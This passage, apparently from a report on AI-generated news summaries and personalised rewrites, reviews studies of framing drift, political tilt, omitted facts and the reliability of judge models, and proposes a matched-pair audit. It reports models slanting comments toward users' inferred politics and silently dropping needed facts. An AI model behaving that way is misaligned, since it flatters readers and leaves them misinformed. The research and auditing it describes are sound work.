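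Pastorino and Moosavi used these two rates to correct the jury's results. Each summary that the jury called framed counts as 0.778 of a framed summary, and each of the others counts as 0.163. If the jury calls a share *p* of a system's summaries framed, its corrected rate is

FR = 0.778*p* + 0.163(1 − *p*) = 0.163 + 0.615*p*

No system's corrected rate can fall below 16.3% or rise above 77.8%, and the correction shrinks every difference between systems to about three-fifths of its original size. For example, the human summaries had corrected rates of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. The jury must have labelled roughly 60% and 24% of them as framed, so the correction reduced a gap of 36 points to 22. The correction also assumes that the jury makes the same errors with every system. If the jury is more likely to mistake fluent writing for framing, the larger models'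 rates are too high.

Larger models used framing more often than human summarizers, especially in political news, where nearly all of them exceeded the human rate. Smaller models often fell below that rate, but Pastorino and Moosavi attribute this partly to poor writing, since a garbled summary can hardly frame a story. Size itself may not be the cause, because within a family of models, the larger ones framed slightly less. Training on this type of summary also lowered the rate by 8 to 19 points. Length may contribute too, as framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83.

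The jury judged each summary without comparing it with the article's framing. If a BBC article presented the meat sales as a scandal, a summary that did the same would count as framed, even though the framing had not changed.

### A study of changed tone

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI summaries with their sources. Four small or old models summarised 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews from CNN and the American public broadcaster NPR. GPT-4o mini then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a summary counted as changed if its label differed from its source's.

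For the reviews, three models changed the label in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, and Phi-3 Mini changed it in 34.5%. For the news interviews, the models' rates were closer together.

| Model | Towards neutral | Away from neutral | Between positive and negative | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.1% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2% | 10.6% | 0.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 9.7% | 0.2% | 22.1% |
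| Phi-3 Mini | 15.5% | 9.9% | 0.8% | 26.2% |

Changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so a newsroom that checked only the average tone would have found little to worry about. Complete reversals were very rare.

Three tone labels cover only a small part of framing. "Council closes bridge, hitting shops" and "Corrosion closes bridge, hitting shops" are both negative, but they blame different things. Alessa and colleagues also looked at which part of the interview each summary drew on. Using embeddings, they found that 4% to 6% of the news summaries were clearly closer to the opening third than to the middle. In a news report, a similar bias would favour whatever the reporter put at the top.

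### Summaries in three browsers

The largest comparison of AI summaries with their sources is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, July 2026), an audit of the summary buttons in web browsers. It covered political articles from 15 American outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right. Software opened every article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and pressed the button as a reader would. All three browsers summarised 13,777 of the articles, producing 41,331 summaries.

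GPT-5.5 measured accuracy by splitting the summaries into sentences and comparing each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% were unverifiable, so they count as additions. Edge had the highest accuracy (88.3%), followed by Comet (83.4%) and Chrome (76.6%). People checked 880 of the verdicts and agreed with 94% of them.

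Xia and colleagues found that most of the errors in that sample were small. Some weren't really errors, such as a correct note that two stock indices were Indian. Only nine of the 880 sentences were entirely invented, but each was in a different summary, so one in ten of the 90 summaries had an invented claim.

About a third of the faulty sentences misattributed something. A typical error was to merge "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". In the Marfield story, this would attribute the traders' estimate of the shops' losses to the engineers as well, making it look like an expert finding.

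GPT-5.2 then rated the political leaning, partisan stance, anger and fear in every article and summary, and another program rated negativity.

| Feature | Reduced, among articles that had it | Introduced, among articles that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Partisan stance | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

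Part of the reduction may come from rating errors. On 25 articles and their summaries, GPT-5.2's ratings matched a person's 74% of the time for fear and 80% for anger and ideological bias. If GPT-5.2 wrongly rates a neutral article as angry, it may well rate the summary correctly, and the summary will seem to have removed anger that was never there. Rating a reworded version of each article that keeps the same framing would show how often this happens.

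Summaries introduced fear more often than any other feature, mainly because they condensed the story and dropped its hedges. One article took 20 paragraphs to conclude that promised government payments were unlikely, and its summaries opened with that conclusion. In another case, the order of information alone raised the fear rating. The article first said that a fire was under control and then explained where it had started, while the summaries began with the fire breaking out.

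### Uneven neutralising

The browsers treated the two American parties differently. They toned down 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those that criticised them. For Democrats, they toned down 34.9% of favourable articles and 33.3% of critical ones.

The table shows the results for each browser. The last column gives the ratio of criticism of Republicans to support for them in the summaries. In the original articles, that ratio was 5.0 to 1.

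| Browser | Pro-Republican articles toned down | Anti-Republican articles toned down | Critical summaries for each favourable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 31% | 20% | 5.0 |
| Chrome | 40% | 24% | 5.2 |
| Edge | 53% | 24% | 7.2 |

Comet's summaries kept the original balance, despite the different percentages, but Edge's did not. Edge was also the most accurate browser, and its accuracy was almost the same for outlets on the left (88.5%) and on the right (88.0%), so a publisher that checked only accuracy would have missed the change in balance.

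Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles to look for an explanation. Articles that favour a party often do so through positive wording, selective emphasis or one-sided quotations, which a summary easily loses. Criticism of a politician is often the news itself, so an accurate summary has to keep it. Criticism of Democrats was also more often a side theme in articles that praised Republicans, so a summary could leave it out.

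These reasons are plausible, but they don't fully explain Edge's results. Edge usually introduced its output as a "clear, concise summary", but sometimes as a "neutral" one. The word "neutral" appeared in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of its summaries of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues think Edge may neutralise pro-Republican articles more strongly.

An earlier study, *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), also reported a tilt, with several well-known models of the time leaning towards the Democrats when summarising 20,344 articles on contested issues, most strongly on gun control and healthcare. Larger models and better prompts do not reliably solve the problem. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) compared 13 models on summaries of several articles at once and found that the medium-sized ones were often the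 fairest. Neither changing the prompt nor using a judge model fixed the sentiment towards named people and groups.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Pastorino and Moosavi found that large models add framing, while Xia and colleagues found that browsers remove bias. Both findings can be right because Pastorino and Moosavi compared AI summaries with one-sentence summaries written by people, while Xia and colleagues compared theirs with the full articles. Suppose that 60% of the articles on a subject are slanted, as are 50% of the AI summaries and 40% of the human ones. The AI summaries are then slanted less often than the articles but more often than the human summaries.

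The sources also differed. The BBC aims to be impartial, so a summary of its articles has little slant to remove and can more easily add some. The browser audit included outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, whose articles often have a strong slant.

The two studies also measured different qualities. Pastorino and Moosavi counted any interpretive angle, while Xia and colleagues looked for political leaning and a few emotions. "Shops count the cost of bridge closure" has an angle but no political leaning or anger, so it would count as framed in the first study and neutral in the second. The browsers' models were also several generations newer.

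The results of Alessa and colleagues are closer to those of Xia and colleagues' audit than they look, because the audit gives separate rates for negative and neutral articles. As shares of all the audit's summaries, about 17% lost a negative tone and 4.5% gained one, so the tone changed in about 22%. Alessa and colleagues found a range of 22% to 26% for news interviews. Most of the browsers' changes in the audit were towards neutral, while the older models' changes in the earlier study went both ways. The two studies' labels were not identical, so the match in the totals may be partly luck.

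### What readers notice

Khatiwada and colleagues tested whether readers would object to a slanted version of a story, as publishers might hope. They used a real article about American emergency managers who could no longer count on federal help after disasters. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrote it with a neutral or an extreme tone, and with balanced or one-sided viewpoints. Each of 180 people read one of four rewrites, and 45 others read the original. Participants rated bias and trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and emotions from 1 to 5.

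| Text | Seemed biased | Trustworthy | Disgust | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 2.62 | 2.84 |
| Neutral tone, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Neutral tone, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| Extreme tone, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 3.36 | 3.40 |
| Extreme tone, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 3.36 | 3.53 |

Readers easily noticed strong language, which raised their disgust and anxiety, but they had more trouble noticing one-sided selection. The neutrally worded one-sided rewrite seemed no more biased to them than the original, although the model was told to leave out opposing views. The experts who vetted the rewrites reread the original before judging each one, and they saw the changes clearly. In a rewrite of another article, about an attack and a travel ban, one expert noticed that the attacker's nationality was missing, so readers could no longer tell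 that the ban did not cover the attacker's country.

The experiment used a single article, and its groups of 45 were too small to reveal slight effects. The participants may also have been inattentive, since the researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers, including some that were AI-generated. When the researchers explained that AI had rewritten the article and showed people the original, average trust fell by about 0.26 points, although the paper's abstract describes a modest improvement. The fall could have come from learning about the AI or from seeing what it had changed.

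### Is making a text neutral a form of drift?

A neutral summary of a partisan article has drifted by definition, but people can still disagree about whether that is a fault.

Xia and colleagues cite research showing that partisan news polarises people and that negative news drives some of them away. Some readers also want calmer versions, as the popularity of Facts Only in TailorMadeTimes showed. Khatiwada and colleagues asked participants whether they would rely on AI summaries that kept the facts but softened distressing language. About 29% were comfortable with this, 34% wanted a clear label, 25% wanted human oversight and only 9% rejected the idea.

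However, tone can also be information. Xia and colleagues point out that emphasis and evaluative language show how urgent or important a journalist thinks an event is, and can reveal the journalist's own views. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) developed a method for preserving an article's moral framing in summaries. In their tests, which included ratings by crowd workers and experts, the method preserved the framing without lowering the summaries' overall quality.

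Neutral wording can also hide a slant without removing it. Suppose a Mill Road shopkeeper writes an angry column that accuses the council of abandoning traders and never mentions the ambulances. A neutral summary might calmly report that the closure could cost shops a fifth of their takings. The summary removes the anger but keeps the one-sided selection, so readers lose the clue that they are getting one person's opinion. Entman similarly argued that reporters can follow the rules of objectivity and still pass on a single dominant frame.

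Whether a change in framing is acceptable depends on whose text it is and what the reader has asked for. Editors can remove loaded adjectives from their own report, and someone who chooses a Liberal or Conservative rewrite has asked for a slant. Neither applies to a browser that summarises somebody else's column, but it can keep the author's position without repeating the tone. Comet wrote that an article defending Donald Trump "argues" that blaming him is misleading, while Edge wrote that it "discusses" whether he is responsible. Comet's wording makes clear that the author has taken a side. A summary of the Marfield column could begin, "A Mill Road shopkeeper argues that the council has abandoned traders", and then add that the column does not mention the ambulance crossing.

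## When the version depends on who the reader is

If the word "shopkeeper" in the prompt made the model leave out the ambulances, most shopkeepers in Marfield will miss the same fact. But if the model leaves the ambulances out of one version in three whoever the reader is, the readers who miss that fact will be a random third of the audience.

### Where the description comes from

An editor can describe the reader in the prompt, as Yu and colleagues did in their test with one line for each audience. Chatbots also collect descriptions of their users. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers followed the politics the statements implied, and one recommended going to church.

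A chatbot can treat a single remark as a lasting trait. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five models chat with a user about something ordinary, such as organising a garage. During the chat, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models then wrote notes for later use. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes recorded the remark, and GPT-6 Luna's notes included advice to use gentle language from then on. A chatbot with that note might simplify the Marfield story for somebody who never asked for a simpler version.

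The reader's past clicks can also serve as a description, with no words at all.

### Headlines built from clicks

Yang, Lian and Ao (2025), in *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*, built a system called FPG that writes a headline for one reader. It turns each headline the reader has clicked on into a list of numbers and measures how similar each one is to the new article. It then adds the lists together, giving the similar ones more weight:

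u = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₙeₙ

Here eⱼ is the j-th clicked headline and αⱼ is its weight. The sum *u* replaces the marker that normally opens a sentence, so it influences every word that follows.

The weights are there because older systems used one fixed summary of the reader for every article, which could bring in facts from the wrong story. In one test, the story was about the golfer Justin Rose equalling a record that Tiger Woods set in 2000, and the reader's history included three headlines about Woods. An older system, PENS-NAML, produced a garbled headline about Woods's first-round score and left Rose out, while FPG wrote that Rose had tied Woods's record. A system that learns from clicks is rewarded for resembling what the reader liked before, and for this reader a headline naming Woods is a closer match than one naming Rose.

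The table compares four systems. The similarity column shows how close the headlines were to the reader's past clicks. FactCC is an automatic checker that compares a headline with its article.

| System | Uses clicks | Average similarity to past clicks | FactCC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | 2.70 | 61.6 |
| PENS-NAML | Yes | 3.93 | 50.2 |
| BART | No | 2.72 | 86.7 |
| FPG | Yes | 2.88 | 89.3 |

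FPG appears to escape the trade-off between personalisation and accuracy mostly because it personalises less. Its similarity score is 0.16 above BART's, while PENS-NAML's is 1.21 above. Its accuracy also comes largely from BART, the pretrained model it starts from. Comparing the older systems is a fairer way to measure how much using clicks reduces accuracy. The four that used clicks scored 50 to 53 on FactCC, and the three that didn't scored 53 to 65.

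### Fact-checks fitted to the reader

Newer models make fewer errors of this kind, but they still measurably lean towards what readers like. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite fact-checkers' explanations of why a claim is true or false. Their method, PERPL, describes each reader by age, gender, education, news habits, favourite topics and thinking style, such as a preference for intuition or careful analysis.

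A language model simulated each reader and chose between explanations, and the rewriter learned from those choices. No real readers took part. Another model, the fidelity auditor, checked whether each explanation kept the verdict and its uncertainty, made only supported claims and credited sources correctly.

The final test covered 271 claims with ten reader profiles each, or 2,710 rewrites per system. Three judge models (Qwen, GPT and GLM) checked fidelity by majority vote. Each then took the reader's role and compared the rewrite with the original explanation, in both orders. A rewrite counted as preferred only if it won in both orders.

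| Rewriter | Passed fidelity check | Preferred by Qwen | Preferred by GPT | Preferred by GLM | Passed and preferred (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERPL (4 billion parameters) | 95.8% | 89.8% | 95.1% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 78.2% | 97.0% | 81.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.6% | 74.2% | 92.0% | 71.0% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.4% | 81.6% | 80.8% | 80.4% | 75.3% |
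| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 85.9% | 82.9% | 85.1% | 69.9% |
| PERPL's model before training | 74.0% | 70.3% | 70.2% | 66.6% | 51.2% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that fidelity and preference do not necessarily align. GPT-6 Astra was the most faithful, but two of the three judges preferred PERPL's rewrites more often. Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites pleased the simulated readers about 85% of the time, yet one in six failed the fidelity check. The GPT judge also scored the two GPT rewriters 15 to 21 points higher than the other judges did, but did not favour Gemini or Claude in this way, so part of the measured preference may come from the GPT judge favouring its own family's prose.

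PERPL's training shows more directly that learning from readers' preferences can make rewrites less faithful. After the first stage, 4.7% of its rewrites failed the fidelity check, which a single judge carried out in this comparison. In the second stage, PERPL wrote new explanations and learned from the ones that simulated readers liked. The share of rewrites preferred to the original rose from 82.7% to 89.8%, but the share that failed the check rose to 6.7%. When PERPL learned only from the single favourite each time, 91.4% were preferred and 11.7% failed. Failures rose even though every explanation it learned to imitate had already passed the auditor.

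The fidelity scores are a poor measure of omissions, because the auditor's instructions allow each explanation to use different evidence. For the claim that plants can absorb all the carbon dioxide people emit, two readers who prefer analytical thinking were told why it is false and that the evidence did not show how much plants and oceans can absorb in total. A reader who prefers intuition got only the verdict and one sentence of support. That reader had a postgraduate degree, so thinking style seems to have affected the explanation more than education did.

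### The matched-pair audit

The matched-pair audit, which varies only the description of the reader, takes six steps.

1. Fix the article, the model, the prompt and the settings, and start a new session for each text so that nothing carries over.
2. Write two descriptions that differ in one trait, such as "a 45-year-old in Marfield who runs a shop" and "a 45-year-old in Marfield who works as a nurse".
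3. Generate at least five versions for each reader on the same day, in mixed order.
4. Remove the labels, then score every version for retention, faithfulness and framing (for example, the order of the facts).
5. Compare versions for different readers with each other, and compare versions for the same reader with each other.
6. Shuffle the reader labels and see how often chance alone gives a gap as large.

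The fifth step supplies the chance baseline. For divergence, the calculation is

Audience effect = (average divergence between versions for different readers) − (average divergence between versions for the same reader)

For a score computed on a single version, such as faithfulness, the editor can compare the average scores for the two readers and shuffle the labels in the same way.

Some research already uses repeated runs as a matter of course. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compared summaries of life interviews, varying one sentence that gave the interviewee's race and gender, and used five runs for each summary. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), an audit of decisions on consumer complaints, shows why repeated runs are needed as a baseline. The researchers scored the same texts again later to see whether the systems had changed. One system's scores had moved by 0.020 on average,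 but they moved by 0.021 when it scored the same text twice, so there was no sign of a change.

### A worked example

Suppose the editors in Marfield generate five versions for a shopkeeper and five for a nurse. All ten keep the closing date (E1) and the engineers' warning (E2).

- For the shopkeeper, three versions drop the ambulances (E4) and two keep all four facts.
- For the nurse, three versions drop the traders' estimate (E3) and two keep all four facts.

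The divergence is 1/2 between a version without E3 and one without E4, and 1/4 between a version that lacks one fact and a complete version.

| Pairs compared | Pairs at 1/2 | Pairs at 1/4 | Pairs at 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper with nurse (25 pairs) | 9 | 12 | 4 | 7.5 / 25 = 0.30 |
| Shopkeeper with shopkeeper (10 pairs) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 / 10 = 0.15 |
| Nurse with nurse (10 pairs) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 / 10 = 0.15 |

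Versions written for the two different readers differ by 0.30, but two versions written for the same reader already differ by 0.15 by chance. The audience effect is therefore 0.15, half of what a comparison between the two readers alone would suggest.

That remaining half could still be luck, since ten versions are not many. There are 252 ways to split ten versions into two groups of five. In 12 of them (4.8%), the gap between the groups is as large as the one the editors found, and in none is it larger. So a gap of this size would be unusual, but not extraordinary, if the labels meant nothing. With three versions per reader, there are only 20 ways to split them, and swapping the two groups always gives a gap of the same size, so even the clearest possible difference would turn up by chance 10% of the time.

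Average retention is 0.85 for both readers, so an editor who compared only retention would have found no difference. Counting how many versions keep each fact is more useful here, because all five versions written for the nurse keep the ambulances, but only two of the shopkeeper's five do.

A test on one article can't show what the model does in general. The editors would need to repeat it on a few dozen stories and shuffle the labels within each story, because versions of one story resemble each other. They would also have to correct for the number of traits they test, because out of twenty traits that make no difference, about one will pass a 5% significance test by luck.

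### Choosing how to describe the reader

The way the prompt conveys a trait can matter more than the trait. According to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), models' answers to different groups described in the same way were more alike than their answers to one group described in different ways. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six common ways of indicating who the user is, including names and plain statements, on seven models. The choice of cue could change the conclusion about bias, and they advise against relying on a single one. For Marfield, this means running the audit once with "a shopkeeper" in the prompt, once with the reader saying "I run a shop on Mill Road", and once with the shop in the chatbot's memory.

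Another control is to give a reader the wrong version on purpose. For each claim, Wen and colleagues had a simulated reader act as judge, comparing the explanation PERPL wrote for that reader's profile with one it wrote for another of the ten profiles. If the profile made no difference, each explanation would win half the time. Among comparisons with a clear winner, the reader's own explanation won 75% when the other profile was random and 83% when it was the least similar of the nine. The adaptation therefore made a difference, at least to the judges. About a third of the comparisons with a random profile had no clear winner, mostly because the judge's choice changed when the two texts swapped places.

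### The same facts for readers with different politics

Researchers have audited political traits most. The study closest to news is *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026). They gave 13 models 450 short news items, which GPT-4.1 had written to contain evidence for both left and right. One item said that after stricter air-quality rules, investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22% while manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12%. Each model commented on the item in up to 200 words, either with no information about the user or with one of nine American political profiles, from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". They instructed the models not to mention the profile.

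Three judge models rated the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Comments from all 13 models shifted towards the politics that the profile suggested. Those from Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted most, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left.

The judges also flagged comments that gave one side's facts but left out the other's. They found this in 9% of comments written without a profile, 20% of those written with one, and 28% when the user had no profile but stated an opinion. One reader might therefore see only the investment and another only the costs. Neither could tell from the comment, because the prompt kept the profile out of the text.

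Fu and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 or as near as possible, which removes most random variation, so the study has no baseline of repeated runs at the settings people use. The prompt also asked for an opinion, which invites the model to take a side in a way that a request to rewrite a news report does not.

Other audits asked questions instead of supplying an article, and found shifts in the same direction.

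- Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, put questions based on national election surveys to ten models, along with 2,700 invented user biographies. Calling the user liberal or conservative moved the answers that way, and did so much more than race, gender, age or education.
- *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of survey questions. When the user began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. A progressive introduction changed little.
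- *AI Pandering* (2026) describes longer conversations in which AI-played users hinted at their politics without stating them. ChatGPT and Grok recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different degrees of confidence in identical facts.

Because the result is lopsided between the two parties, an editor's audit needs a version for a progressive reader, one for a conservative reader, and one written with no description of the reader. Comparing only the progressive version with the one written without a description might show no effect, even though progressive and conservative readers get very different texts.

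Summaries may shift less with the reader's politics than answers to questions do. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models summarise the same articles with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left or right. The summaries tended to drift towards the centre. A single automatic evaluator scored them all, and it would have missed some of the slant if it also tended to rate text as "centre". Still, a model that stays near the centre when told to lean left probably won't lean far left just because a reader mentions voting Democrat. None of these studies had models adapt full news reports for readers of different politics, with several runs for each, so the size of the effect on such versions is still unknown.

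### A preference for short answers

A harmless-looking preference can make a model leave out more facts than a description of the person does. Cahyono's test has 100 everyday questions, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and Cahyono reviewed. They cover subjects such as health, money and safety, and each has two or three points the user needs to know. The same five models answered them with and without the extra line "Prefers short, simple answers" in memory.

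| Model | Answers missing a needed point | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Describing the user as anxious and bad with numbers, without any request for brevity, added only 3 to 12 points. The test compared matched pairs, keeping the questions and other facts the same, and the judges didn't know which answers had the extra line. It used two runs for each of a hundred questions, which is enough to establish an average effect but not to diagnose any one answer.

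Short answers could still include the facts. When asked where to put a generator, Gemini gave a 23-word answer that included the advice to keep it away from the house.

### When a different selection misleads

Journalists have good reasons for tailoring stories. One journalist told Yu and colleagues that adapting to the audience was among their main tasks. For a story about music and recovery from surgery, the journalist mentioned Taylor Swift to younger listeners and Metallica to older ones. Tailoring can also reach people whom the standard report excludes, such as households where German is not the first language. Yu and colleagues warn that strict consistency checks could push publishers to give everyone the same text, which would harm readers who need a different one.

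On the other side, a public broadcaster's editor described a "campfire", a shared space where people talk about the same news, and a commercial editor defended "the things that everyone has to know". These were fears about what personalisation might do, and the interviews did not measure harm to audiences. A media manager in Malaysia doubted that there was a single public sphere to lose.

Versions can satisfy both sides if they differ in emphasis but share the essential facts. A version's choice of facts is misleading if it would lead a reader who trusts it to a conclusion or decision that the full report would have prevented. An editor can test this by asking someone who has read only one version a question that the full report answers, such as whether an ambulance can still cross the river.

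Omissions are worse when they depend on the reader's interests. Suppose supporters of the council get versions without the traders' estimate, and its critics get versions without the ambulance crossing. Each group then loses the fact that would help it understand the other, even though every sentence it reads is true. Random omissions at the same rate would leave some people on both sides with the whole story. The matched-pair audit can distinguish omissions that depend on the reader from random ones.

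Consent only partly changes the judgement. Some readers of TailorMadeTimes chose their own versions, but a reader whose chatbot acts on an old remark hasn't made that choice. A notice such as "some details left out" is more honest than silence, but the shopkeeper still doesn't learn about the ambulances.

Cahyono's tests of two remedies support the same conclusion. When Gemini's memory described an anxious user who liked brevity, and the prompt asked it to keep the answer simple, 68% of its answers lacked a needed point. One remedy was an instruction never to leave out important information, and to say so if details were missing. It cut silent omissions from 54% to 5%, but 58% of the answers still lacked a needed point. The other remedy had the model list the must-know points before it saw the user's profile, and then write the answer. This restored more of the missing content in four of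 the five models.

A newsroom that has already chosen its essential facts has done the first half of that. It can give the model E1 to E4 as fixed content, then add the description of the reader. The shopkeepers' version can still open with the fifth of takings, as long as it mentions the ambulances in one short sentence further down.

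## How far checkers can be trusted, and how many versions to check

Even with the essential facts in the prompt, a model will get some versions wrong, and a checker will miss some of those. Editors who know what share of wrong versions their checker misses can estimate how many wrong ones reach readers. But most published figures measure only how often a checker agrees with people, and a checker can almost always agree with people and still catch few errors.

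### What an agreement figure hides

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), annotators decided whether 130 short readouts of a coding model's internal goals were faithful, and two judge models did the same.

| Judge model | Agreement with people | Faithful readouts accepted | Other readouts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.8% | 121 of 122 | 1 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.2% | 119 of 122 | 6 of 8 |

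A program that accepted everything would also have agreed with people 93.8% of the time, so the last two columns are more useful. For a checker of news versions, *sensitivity* is the share of wrong versions it flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct versions it passes. GPT-5's specificity here was 99.2%, but its sensitivity was 12.5%. Eight bad readouts are too few to measure sensitivity well (GPT-5's could be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%), and the readouts weren't news. But news versions by recent models are mostly correct too, so a checker's rate of agreement with people can be misleading there as well.

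In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, people agreed with 94% of GPT-5.5's verdicts, one of the best results on texts by recent models. GPT-5.5 flagged 17.2% of the summaries' sentences as faulty. If the sentences that people checked were typical, the actual share was between about 11% (if every disagreement was a false alarm) and about 23% (if every disagreement was a missed error).

Public rankings avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The best checkers on LLM-AggreFact score about 80%. Suppose a checker's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, and 40 of 1,000 claims are wrong. It will flag 32 of the wrong claims and 192 of the correct ones, so six of every seven flags will be false alarms. News sentences may be easier to check than the claims in that collection, as the 94% suggests.

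None of these figures covers omissions. Yu and colleagues used an automatic retention check for those, and it agreed with human judgments at a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### When the human labels are wrong

These comparisons treat the human verdict as correct. *Averaging Bias* tested whether people who call a whole summary faithful have really checked each sentence. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Five open models judged every sentence in four collections of summaries, and the researchers combined each summary's verdicts by taking either the minimum, which fails a summary for one bad sentence, or the mean, which gives partial credit. The human labels matched the mean better than the minimum with all five models in two collections, and with three of the five in the other two.

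The researchers then looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the collection. A person reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unsupported. A strict checker can therefore be marked wrong for catching errors that people missed. Even the best of the five models, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with a careful reader on 10% to 14% of sentences, and the worst disagreed on up to 29%.

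*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps in two older collections of news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the original labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two of the researchers re-examined 141 cases in which the two models and the label did not all agree. Both models contradicted the label in 84 cases, and the researchers sided with the models in 70 of those 84. With the revised labels, the models' accuracy was between 90% and 96%.

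That improvement is probably overstated, because the researchers read the models' explanations before deciding, and fluent explanations may have swayed them. They also didn't re-examine cases where both models agreed with the label, so any error shared by the models and the label remained. Working separately, the two researchers agreed with each other on 83% to 88% of the disputed cases. A newsroom testing its own checker should therefore have two editors label single claims rather than whole versions, and hide the checker's verdicts from them until they finish.

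### Length, order, family and style

A checker that fails a version for any unsupported claim will fail long versions more often. If it wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, the chance that it flags an entirely correct version with *n* claims is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 14% for five claims and 37% for fifteen. Averaging scores across claims can instead hide errors in long versions, since one false claim barely lowers the average. It is safer to compare versions of similar length, or to report both the number and the share of unsupported claims.

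A judge model choosing between two texts may change its choice when their order is swapped, as often happened in Wen and colleagues' test of personalised fact-checks. An editor who uses a judge to pick the best of several drafts can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie.

In that test, the GPT judge also seemed to favour rewrites by GPT models. A judge from another company helps with favouritism, but it doesn't make the two models' mistakes independent. Atasoy and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on 91% to 94% of the summaries tested. The two models jointly contradicted the label in 84 cases, and the researchers decided that both models were wrong in 14 of them.

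Style and genre can affect a judge too, especially one without a source to check against. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models only the text of real news stories and asked whether each was real or fake. GPT-5.2 labeled 20.9% of 1,421 entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of 379 hard-news stories. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors in either genre.

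Lai then had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment stories in a harder news style, keeping the main facts. If the gossipy style had caused the distrust, the rewrites should have seemed more credible. Instead, the share that GPT-5.2 called fake rose from 22% to 32%. Rewriting corrected 2 of GPT-5.2's 11 errors but turned 7 of its 39 correct verdicts into errors. Only nine verdicts changed, and a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence that a harder style raises suspicion, and no evidence that it reduces suspicion.

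Some of the models' reasons would no longer apply if they had a source. In 35 of the 85 errors that Lai examined, the model treated claims about private lives as impossible to verify. A checker comparing the Marfield versions with the report only has to decide whether the report contains a claim, not whether a bridge in Marfield is plausible. A reader who pastes a version into a chatbot and asks whether it is true gets a weaker check, because the chatbot doesn't have the report.

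Better prompts did not reliably help. Telling the model that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news removed about half of DeepSeek's remaining false alarms, but with GPT-5.2 it corrected 3 errors out of 33 and introduced 7 new ones. DeepSeek also changed its verdict on 94 of the 249 entertainment stories it had wrongly called fake when Lai reran them with the same prompt and the temperature at 0.

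### Correcting a measured error rate

Because a checker both misses errors and raises false alarms, the share of versions it flags is not the share that are wrong. If a share *t* of the versions is wrong, then

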